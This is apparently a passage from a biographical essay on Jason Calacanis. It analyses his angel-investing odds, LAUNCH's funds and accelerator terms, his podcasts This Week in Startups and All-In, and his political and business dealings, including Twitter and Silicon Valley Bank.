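Calacanis's own figures give a rough idea of how many investments an angel needs to make. He estimates that about 50,000 startups a year apply to LAUNCH or its larger competitor, Y Combinator, and that about 20 companies worth more than $1 billion emerge each year. If an investor could narrow the 50,000 down to 1,000 that included all 20, each investment would have a 2 per cent chance of success. Someone who made 30 investments would miss all 20 companies about 55 per cent of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). With 100 investments, that chance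 falls to 13 per cent.

One successful investment can pay for many failures. If an investor put $25,000 into a startup worth $5 million, and the company grew to be worth $1 billion with as much dilution as Uber, the stake would be worth about $1.6 million, enough for more than 60 investments of the same size. Calacanis's Uber stake, at $100 million, would have paid for 4,000 such investments. Even if the other six of his first seven investments had lost everything, the seven together would have returned more than 500 times their cost.

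That makes it hard to judge his skill from his results. If each investment had the same 2 per cent chance of success, about 130 out of every 1,000 investors who made seven investments each would own part of a billion-dollar company by luck alone, and those investors are the most likely to write books. Calacanis partly concedes this, saying he hit "three or four lottery tickets".

More than one success is better evidence, but he has also made far more than seven investments. Ferriss (2022), in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*, introduced him as an investor in more than 300 startups over the previous decade. At those odds, an investor with no special talent for choosing among good startups would get about six billion-dollar companies from 300 investments. His investments in Uber, Robinhood and Calm show that he had access to good deals. The returns on his funds would be a fairer test because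 they include the failures, but LAUNCH's memo to investors in its fourth fund gives no returns for the first three.

### Free pitches

Calacanis found many of the startups he invested in through events, much as he had found stories and advertisers through parties in New York. From 2007 to 2009, he and Michael Arrington, the founder of the technology news site TechCrunch, ran TechCrunch50, a conference where new companies presented their products. An organiser of such a conference sees hundreds of applications and meets the best founders before most investors do.

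Founders who wanted to meet angels elsewhere often had to pay. Some groups charged $1,000 to $8,000 for a presentation of 10 or 15 minutes. The fee gave organisers a reason to accept weak companies, since they earned money whether or not anyone invested. Calacanis thought the fees preyed on people with little money, and in October 2009 he wrote a series of angry blog posts, one of which called for a "jihad" against a group called the Keiretsu Forum. Fred Wilson and Brad Feld, another well-known venture capitalist, supported his criticism.

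That December he announced the Open Angel Forum, which charged neither founders nor investors. The organisers chose six companies for each event and gave them ten minutes each. They admitted only angels who had made at least four investments in the previous year, so founders would not waste time on people who liked hearing pitches but never invested. The forum spread from Los Angeles to five other cities.

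It never published figures on how many companies raised money. Banister's driver had been giving her cards for Uber, and she told Fortune that she met Travis Kalanick at a pitch at one of the forums. She invested in Uber in the same round as Calacanis. Calacanis gave up the fees, but he got to know founders looking for money and angels who might invest alongside him.

### Y Combinator

Y Combinator, which Altman ran at the time, began in 2005 and is the best-known accelerator. Accelerators invest in groups of young startups, train them for a few months and introduce them to investors. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Data Sheet*, compared Y Combinator's Demo Day, when the startups present to a room packed with investors, to a debutante ball.

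In 2016, Y Combinator barred Calacanis from Demo Day, the busiest event of its kind, although he could still approach the companies privately. Altman wrote on Hacker News, Y Combinator's forum, that the decision followed feedback from Y Combinator founders about their dealings with him. The criticism was awkward for Calacanis, who had campaigned for better treatment of founders.

LAUNCH later set up an email address and asked founders rejected by Y Combinator to forward their applications. Hundreds did, according to LAUNCH, and many joined its programmes. Y Combinator accepts fewer than 2 per cent of applicants, but Calacanis believes the top fifth are about equally good, which would leave many good founders among those it rejects.

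### LAUNCH's funds

After TechCrunch50, Calacanis started his own conference, which became the LAUNCH Festival. In 2013 he set out to raise $10 million for a fund that would invest in startups from the conference. He planned to put $25,000 to $100,000 into five to ten of them a year. David Sacks, later his co-host on *All-In*, invested in the fund. Calacanis says he raised this fund and a second one of the same size from friends "around the poker table". A third fund, of $44 million, was the first to include money from institutions.

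Calacanis set a target of $100 million for the fourth fund and advertised it to the public, including his podcast listeners. American rules let a fund advertise publicly if it checks that every investor is accredited, meaning wealthy enough to meet a legal test of income or assets. Funds that raise money privately can usually take an investor's word for it. LAUNCH reported more than $60 million of interest from the public and more than $25 million in signed commitments. The fund's 250 places for accredited investors were full.

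The plan was for the fund to back more than 400 startups and end up owning at least 10 per cent of each of the best 20 or so, the top 5 per cent. First investments of $25,000 to $125,000 in 400 startups would total $10 million to $50 million, leaving much of the $100 million fund for companies that were doing well. Calacanis says LAUNCH invests more when a startup doubles or triples its revenue. If LAUNCH owned 10 per cent of a company, the company would have to sell for $1 billion for that stake to return the whole $100 million.

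To make this possible, LAUNCH negotiates the right to invest again. Its memo says it may put $250,000 into a startup after the accelerator or take half of the startup's first funding round. Another version of the memo gives the amount as $500,000.

The arrangement can hurt founders, because if LAUNCH has the right to invest but doesn't, other investors may suspect that it knows something bad about the company. Y Combinator had a similar problem when its partners invested in only some of its startups. *YC Investment Policy and Email List* (Altman, 2014) announced that YC's partners would have to wait until some time after Demo Day, or until a larger funding round known as a Series A, so that investors would pay less attention to the partners' choices.

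### The programmes in 2025 and 2026

The main way into LAUNCH for new founders is Founder University, a course that began in 2022. It is mostly online, with some sessions in Austin, Texas, and accepts about 10 per cent of applicants, according to Founder University's *LAUNCH Tech Pre-Accelerator run by Jason Calacanis*. StartupIntros, a directory for founders, reported more than 300 participants in each group and a $700 deposit, refundable to those who attend everything. The course lasts 10 weeks according to Founder University's *Turn your startup idea into a reality*, but 12 according to LAUNCH's website.

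The accelerator takes companies that already have a product and customers. Amonimo (2025), in *Jason Calacanis Opens Launch Accelerator Cohort 35 With $125K Investment Offers*, reported that its 35th group would start that September. LAUNCH tells applicants that the terms are not negotiable. The options below come from the website of LAUNCH, and the stakes from its fund memo and its advice to accelerator applicants:

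| Programme | Length | Investment | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder University | 12 weeks | $25,000 or $125,000 | 2.5% for $25,000 |
| LAUNCH Accelerator | 14 weeks | $125,000 | 7% |
| Direct investment | – | Varies | Varies |
| The Syndicate | – | $250,000 or more | Varies |

An investment of $25,000 for 2.5 per cent values a startup at $1 million, and $125,000 for 7 per cent values it at about $1.8 million. Both valuations are well below that of Uber's first angel round. Investing at lower valuations gives LAUNCH more room for gains, but founders give up a lot of equity for little money.

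The Syndicate has more than 10,000 accredited members, who decide deal by deal whether to invest. Calacanis told Vincent that a typical deal had 100 to 150 investors, who put in $7,000 each on average. That comes to between $700,000 and about $1 million per deal.

LAUNCH also runs a version of Founder University in Riyadh with Sanabil, an investment company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. A programme for Japanese founders meets in Tokyo and San Francisco. Calacanis advertised it in his newsletter post *Founder x Angel University Tokyo* (Calacanis, 2025), with applications closing that November.

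In mid-2026 Calacanis said that he invested in about 100 new companies a year through LAUNCH and Founder University. In 2023 he had given the number as 100 to 150, chosen from 15,000 applications. The accelerator can account for only part of that. It had run 28 groups by about 2023 and was starting its 35th in September 2025, a pace of three or four a year. LAUNCH's *Apply for Funding* lists 7 to 14 startups per group, so the accelerator would supply 21 to 56 companies a year.

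Most of the others would have to come from Founder University, which had invested in only 26 startups in its first 21 months, about 3 per cent of its graduates. With three groups of 300 a year, that rate would add about 27. The two programmes would then produce 48 to 83 investments. Calacanis's figure is therefore plausible if Founder University now backs a larger share of its graduates or LAUNCH invests directly in a fair number of new companies.

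## This Week in Startups and All-In

Calacanis also meets founders and investors through his podcasts. The first, *This Week in Startups*, began on 1 May 2009, around the time he became a scout for Sequoia. His first guest was Brian Alvey, his old partner at Weblogs Inc., who by then ran the publishing software company Crowd Fusion.

### From one show to a network

*This Week in Startups* lasted about an hour and had few speakers. Tubefilter's *Jason Calacanis Covers Startups With a 'TWiST'* (2009) preferred this to *This Week in Tech*, an established podcast on which the reviewer thought too many people talked at once. The review also said that Calacanis's career helped him ask founders the right questions. Another early guest was Seth Sternberg of Meebo, an instant-messaging website.

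By May 2010 This Week in Startups was part of a network called ThisWeekIn. Calacanis founded the network with the actor Kevin Pollak and Mark Jeffrey, Mahalo's chief technology officer, who became the network's chief executive. It raised $300,000 from Calacanis and two other angel investors, Matt Coffin and Sky Dayton. Calacanis said the network would copy Weblogs Inc. by trying many shows and putting more money into the successful ones.

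Pollak had joined after touring Calacanis's offices. He told the Los Angeles Times in *Web vets bet online video is ready for a TV takeover* (2010) that he had been in the studio for about a minute when he decided to make "a Charlie Rose show with a sense of humor". His celebrity guests brought in people who had no interest in startups, but he complained to his partners that the network's programmes looked cheap.

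*This Week in Startups* and Pollak's show each had more than 100,000 views or downloads a week, according to Tubefilter's *Jason Calacanis Doubles Down on Live Web Shows, ‘This Week In’* (2010). Streaming Media's *The Latest Online Network* put the total for all eight shows at 450,000, so the other six averaged at most about 42,000 each. One of them, *This Week in iPad*, reached seventh place among technology podcasts on iTunes within five weeks.

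Calacanis closed the network in December 2012. It was breaking even, but he told his mailing list that it had "limited upside" and returned its remaining money to the angel investors, socalTECH's *ThisWeekIn.com To Wind Down Video Podcasting Network* (2012) reported. He kept *This Week in Startups*. Ian Rogers, who ran the music technology company Topspin, planned to continue *This Week in Music* as an occasional programme, according to Hypebot's *ThisWeekIn Closing, But Topspin CEO Ian Rogers Says He’ll Continue*.

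### Sponsors and co-hosts

Sourcebits, which built apps for other businesses, sponsored This Week in Startups in January 2013. According to the notes for the episode *News Roundtable with Ben Parr and James Altucher* (2013), listeners who took a meeting with Sourcebits would also get 15 minutes with Calacanis. A little over three years earlier, he had attacked groups that charged founders to meet investors. The Sourcebits offer was much less harmful because it required only their time, but it did make access to an investor part of a sales pitch.

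The journalist Molly Wood, who had hosted *Marketplace Tech* on public radio, became co-host of *This Week in Startups* in December 2021. She joined LAUNCH as an investor at the same time, according to Obvious' *From Journalist to VC with Molly Wood* (2022), so both hosts were looking for companies to back. The notes to the episode that introduced her, *Web3 wars & Rivian Q3 earnings with our new co-host Molly Wood!* (2021), list three sponsors, which sold security compliance software, business insurance and data analysis tools. Wood left the show in 2023.

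This Week in Startups now comes out several times a week. Its episode numbers rose from 318 in January 2013 to 1,349 when Wood joined, a little over two a week, and then to 2,156 by 25 July 2025, more than four a week. Calacanis and his current co-host, the technology journalist Alex Wilhelm, also discuss the news, including tariffs and presidential orders, although the programme's website promises to ignore "the noise of the headlines" and concentrate on how people build companies.

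### Interviewing founders as an investor

An interview gives an investor an hour to question a founder about the product, customers and competition without committing any money. The founder gets publicity and a reason to answer when the investor calls later. Calacanis met Travis Kalanick of Uber this way. A podcast also reaches founders he has never met, who may apply to LAUNCH, and wealthy listeners, who may join The Syndicate or invest in his funds.

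The show can also help startups he already knows. In early 2022, ten companies from LAUNCH's Founder University gave rapid pitches on it, according to notes on Digital Podcast. Any of them might have gained customers or investors.

Calacanis has a conflict of interest when he discusses a company he partly owns. Favourable coverage can bring a startup customers or persuade another investor to pay more for its shares, and both make his stake more valuable. A hostile article in Silicon Alley Reporter might have lost him an advertisement, but criticism on the show could hurt an investment worth far more. The show's website credits him with early investments in more than 400 companies, so the problem must come up often.

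If Calacanis discloses a stake in a company, listeners can discount his praise for it, but they still don't hear from a rival he left out. But an investor with money at risk may know more about a business than a reporter does, and founders may speak more freely to someone who has run companies himself.

### All-In

*All-In* grew out of a poker game. Calacanis and three of the regular players, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg, started recording their conversations in March 2020, when the pandemic kept them at home. The four call themselves "the Besties". Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive, had invested early in the workplace messaging company Slack. Sacks had been PayPal's first chief operating officer and had co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. Friedberg had sold a company to Monsanto for $1.1 billion and later took charge of Ohalo, an agricultural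 technology business.

Calacanis moderates *All-In* but also gives his own opinions. He told Tim Ferriss in 2022 that his co-hosts were opinionated friends who had never had a boss, and that the result was "a bit chaotic". According to a machine-written summary of that interview on Summify, the show was modelled on *The McLaughlin Group*, a television programme on which journalists argued about the week's politics.

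The show soon had a much larger audience than his other podcasts. In late 2022, Newcomer's *Going All-In on the Tech/Media War* called it the second most popular technology podcast. By July 2025, each episode had about 750,000 downloads and YouTube views, and the show was among the top 100 podcasts in the United States. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Podcast Is Now Hot in Washington Too* (Sayre and Simonetti, 2025) cites Podscribe, a market research firm, rather than the hosts for the audience figure. The YouTube channel had more than a million subscribers by 2026.

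All four hosts could use that attention in their main jobs. Julia Black of The Information profiled the show in late 2023, and a person familiar with the production told her that the hosts used it to find deals and become known to limited partners. Black added that the podcast arguably distracted people from the hosts' poor couple of years as investors.

The hosts refused to be interviewed for that profile. When Jon Steinberg, an editor at The Information, first asked in August 2022, Calacanis replied politely that they were "not doing any press". A week later the hosts discussed the request on air, and Calacanis agreed with Sacks that the article would probably be a "hit piece". Calacanis answered Black's final questions with two poop emojis. He did give an interview that November, on Newcomer's podcast. Steinberg thought the profile was fair and called the show "genuinely interesting and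 entertaining".

An episode from the summer of 2025 shows how close the hosts are to the companies they discuss. They and their guest, Kalanick, talked about reports that he wanted to do a deal with Pony.ai, a maker of self-driving vehicles, with Uber's help. Calacanis and Sacks were both early investors in Uber.

### Tickets and tequila

Much of the money comes from selling expensive things to a small part of the audience. About 700 people attended the first All-In Summit, in Miami Beach from 15 to 17 May 2022. The organisers chose them from applicants, much as Calacanis had once admitted only important people to some of his New York parties. Elon Musk spoke at the event.

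The summit moved to Los Angeles the next year. In 2024, 1,950 people attended and tickets cost $7,500, which would total $14.6 million if everyone paid full price. Tickets for the September 2025 summit cost about the same. A typical episode in 2025 had about 385 downloads and views for every person who attended the 2024 summit.

In June 2025 the hosts released 7,500 bottles of All-In tequila at $1,200 each. They sold out within 48 hours, for $9 million at the list price. The hosts also run the Liquidity Summit, a smaller conference for investors and executives in California's wine country, with the New York Stock Exchange as a sponsor. Calacanis described the 2026 programme in an interview for the exchange's video channel, NYSE's *All-In Liquidity*.

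Sales of the tequila and the 2024 conference tickets come to nearly $24 million. That is much closer to the revenue Calacanis had wanted from ThisWeekIn, though the hosts made it by selling other products to the podcast's audience. The profits are not public, and conferences and tequila both cost a lot to produce.

### Trump, Sacks and Washington

The show's political importance grew quickly in 2024. In June, Sacks and Palihapitiya hosted a fundraiser at Sacks's San Francisco house that raised about $12 million for Donald Trump. They explained their reasons in an episode listed on *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*. Trump came on the podcast two weeks after the fundraiser, complimented Sacks on the house and talked about taxes and foreign policy.

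Calacanis asked Trump to promise that American companies could bring in more of the best and brightest people from abroad. Trump said foreigners who graduated from American colleges should automatically get a green card, which lets them live and work in the country permanently. The offer was striking from a candidate campaigning against immigration, and within a day his campaign said it would apply only to the most thoroughly vetted graduates.

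After the election, Trump made Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks has said he never expected to go into government until Trump came on *All-In*. He held the post until March 2026 while continuing to host the show, and he still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Cabinet members became regular guests. After the hosts interviewed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at the White House, Friedberg called the day one of the best of his life.

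On 23 July 2025 *All-In* and the Hill and Valley Forum, a group of legislators and technology investors, held a conference in Washington to mark the release of the White House's AI Action Plan. Sacks had helped write the plan, which contained more than 90 recommendations, many of them meant to loosen regulation and speed up the building of data centres. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) describes the hosts on white chairs in front of American flags, interviewing Vice President JD Vance and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump gave the main speech and signed executive orders on AI. Sacks was presenting his own policy at an event his podcast had helped organise, and his friends asked many of the questions.

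Friendship has also affected what the hosts cover. Musk and Trump fell out in June 2025 over the president's spending bill, and listeners were eager to hear about it, but the hosts said nothing at first. They discussed it in July, when the quarrel resumed, and Calacanis described it as "a bit of back and forth between two of our friends".

### Calacanis's own politics

The four hosts differ politically. Calacanis did not host the Trump fundraiser, and he has argued with members of the administration. In This Week in Startups' *Behind the scenes at the ALL-IN AI SUMMIT* (2025), he said he had debated immigration with Vance in Washington and criticised Energy Secretary Chris Wright for dismissing solar power. He wants more skilled immigrants but is unhappy with the H-1B visa, the main permit for skilled foreign workers. In the same episode he said employers exploit the system to underpay people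 who cannot easily change jobs.

On other subjects he is closer to his co-hosts. He was an early supporter of the campaign that removed Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's progressive district attorney, in 2022. He later moved from California to Texas, and he shares Sacks's low opinion of the press.

The differences came up again after the elections of November 2026, in which the Republicans did badly. Koebler (2026), in *Silicon Valley Podcast Hosts Try to Understand Why Regular People Are Mad*, quotes Sacks lamenting that "we lost a huge part of our base" and insisting that the economy was quite good. Calacanis suggested that people below a certain income should pay no tax. Koebler's openly hostile article describes all four hosts as out of touch and mocks Calacanis for starting to say "revenue" when he meant income. The criticism of his language was fair, since he also called the angry voters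 "the bottom half of non-equity holders". But his tax proposal at least accepted that many people were short of money, while Sacks attributed much of their anger to perception.

### Musk's purchase of Twitter

Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion in April 2022 and tried to back out that July. Twitter sued him in Delaware, and court filings in September made hundreds of his private messages public. Many were from Calacanis, an old friend. Musk had invested in Calacanis's company, Mahalo.

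In the messages, Calacanis offered to serve as a board member or adviser and said that running Twitter was his dream job. He also proposed ways to shrink the company, such as requiring staff to come into the office two days a week, which he expected would make a fifth of them quit. Readers mocked the messages as flattery, although some of the advice was specific and Musk did cut the staff drastically after he took over.

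A more serious problem arose in May, when Calacanis invited members of his syndicate to invest in the purchase through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to pool investments in one deal. Musk asked him why he was "marketing an SPV to randos". Musk said that his bankers and family office manager thought Calacanis was misusing their friendship, and that the offer made Musk look desperate.

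Calacanis replied that these were existing members of his syndicate rather than strangers, that they had already committed more than $100 million, and that he only wanted to help. He apologised and agreed to cancel the offer. His explanation is believable, because raising money from that group was his normal business. But syndicate leaders usually keep part of the members' profits, and this deal was at least a hundred times the normal size, so it could have been very valuable to him. He had also begun to sell it without making sure Musk agreed.

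When Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October, Calacanis and Sacks helped with the changeover. Newcomer, which interviewed Calacanis shortly before Thanksgiving, noted reports that he was part of Musk's "war room". Calacanis had told the interviewers beforehand that he would not talk about Twitter, and he did not discuss it in the interview.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held the cash of thousands of startups. Federal insurance covered only the first $250,000 of each customer's deposits, and more than 90 per cent of the money in the bank was uninsured. On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next day.

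On Saturday Calacanis posted on Twitter, in capital letters, that people should be "absolutely terrified" and that terror was the proper reaction to a bank run. He called on President Biden and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen to go on television and guarantee all deposits up to $10 million, or the crisis would "spiral into chaos". Critics accused him of spreading panic and of wanting the government to rescue rich investors who normally complained about its interference.

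He can't have caused the run on Silicon Valley Bank, which had already closed. But depositors at other banks who believed him had every reason to withdraw their money on Monday morning, and enough withdrawals would have caused the failures he was predicting. He also had an interest in the outcome as an investor in hundreds of startups, the kind of company that banked at Silicon Valley Bank. He was right, though, that uninsured deposits were the central problem. On Sunday evening the government guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, with no $10 million limit, but it did not protect the banks' shareholders.

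### This Week in AI

Calacanis now hosts a third podcast, *This Week in AI*, and AI also takes up much of the other two. On *This Week in Startups* in July 2025, he and Wilhelm were enthusiastic about open-source robots, whose designs anyone can use and change, but he said he was afraid that China would repeat the success of Huawei, its giant maker of telecoms equipment. On 21 August 2026, the hosts of *All-In* discussed whether the AI industry could regulate itself and whether companies should release their models openly. According to the episode summary, Palihapitiya questioned predictions of doom and Friedberg addressed safety and transparency. That November, Calacanis argued on the news channel MS NOW that Chinese dominance of AI would threaten all of humanity, according to *Diversity of Thought?* (Houck, 2026), an admiring account on the conservative site NewsBusters.
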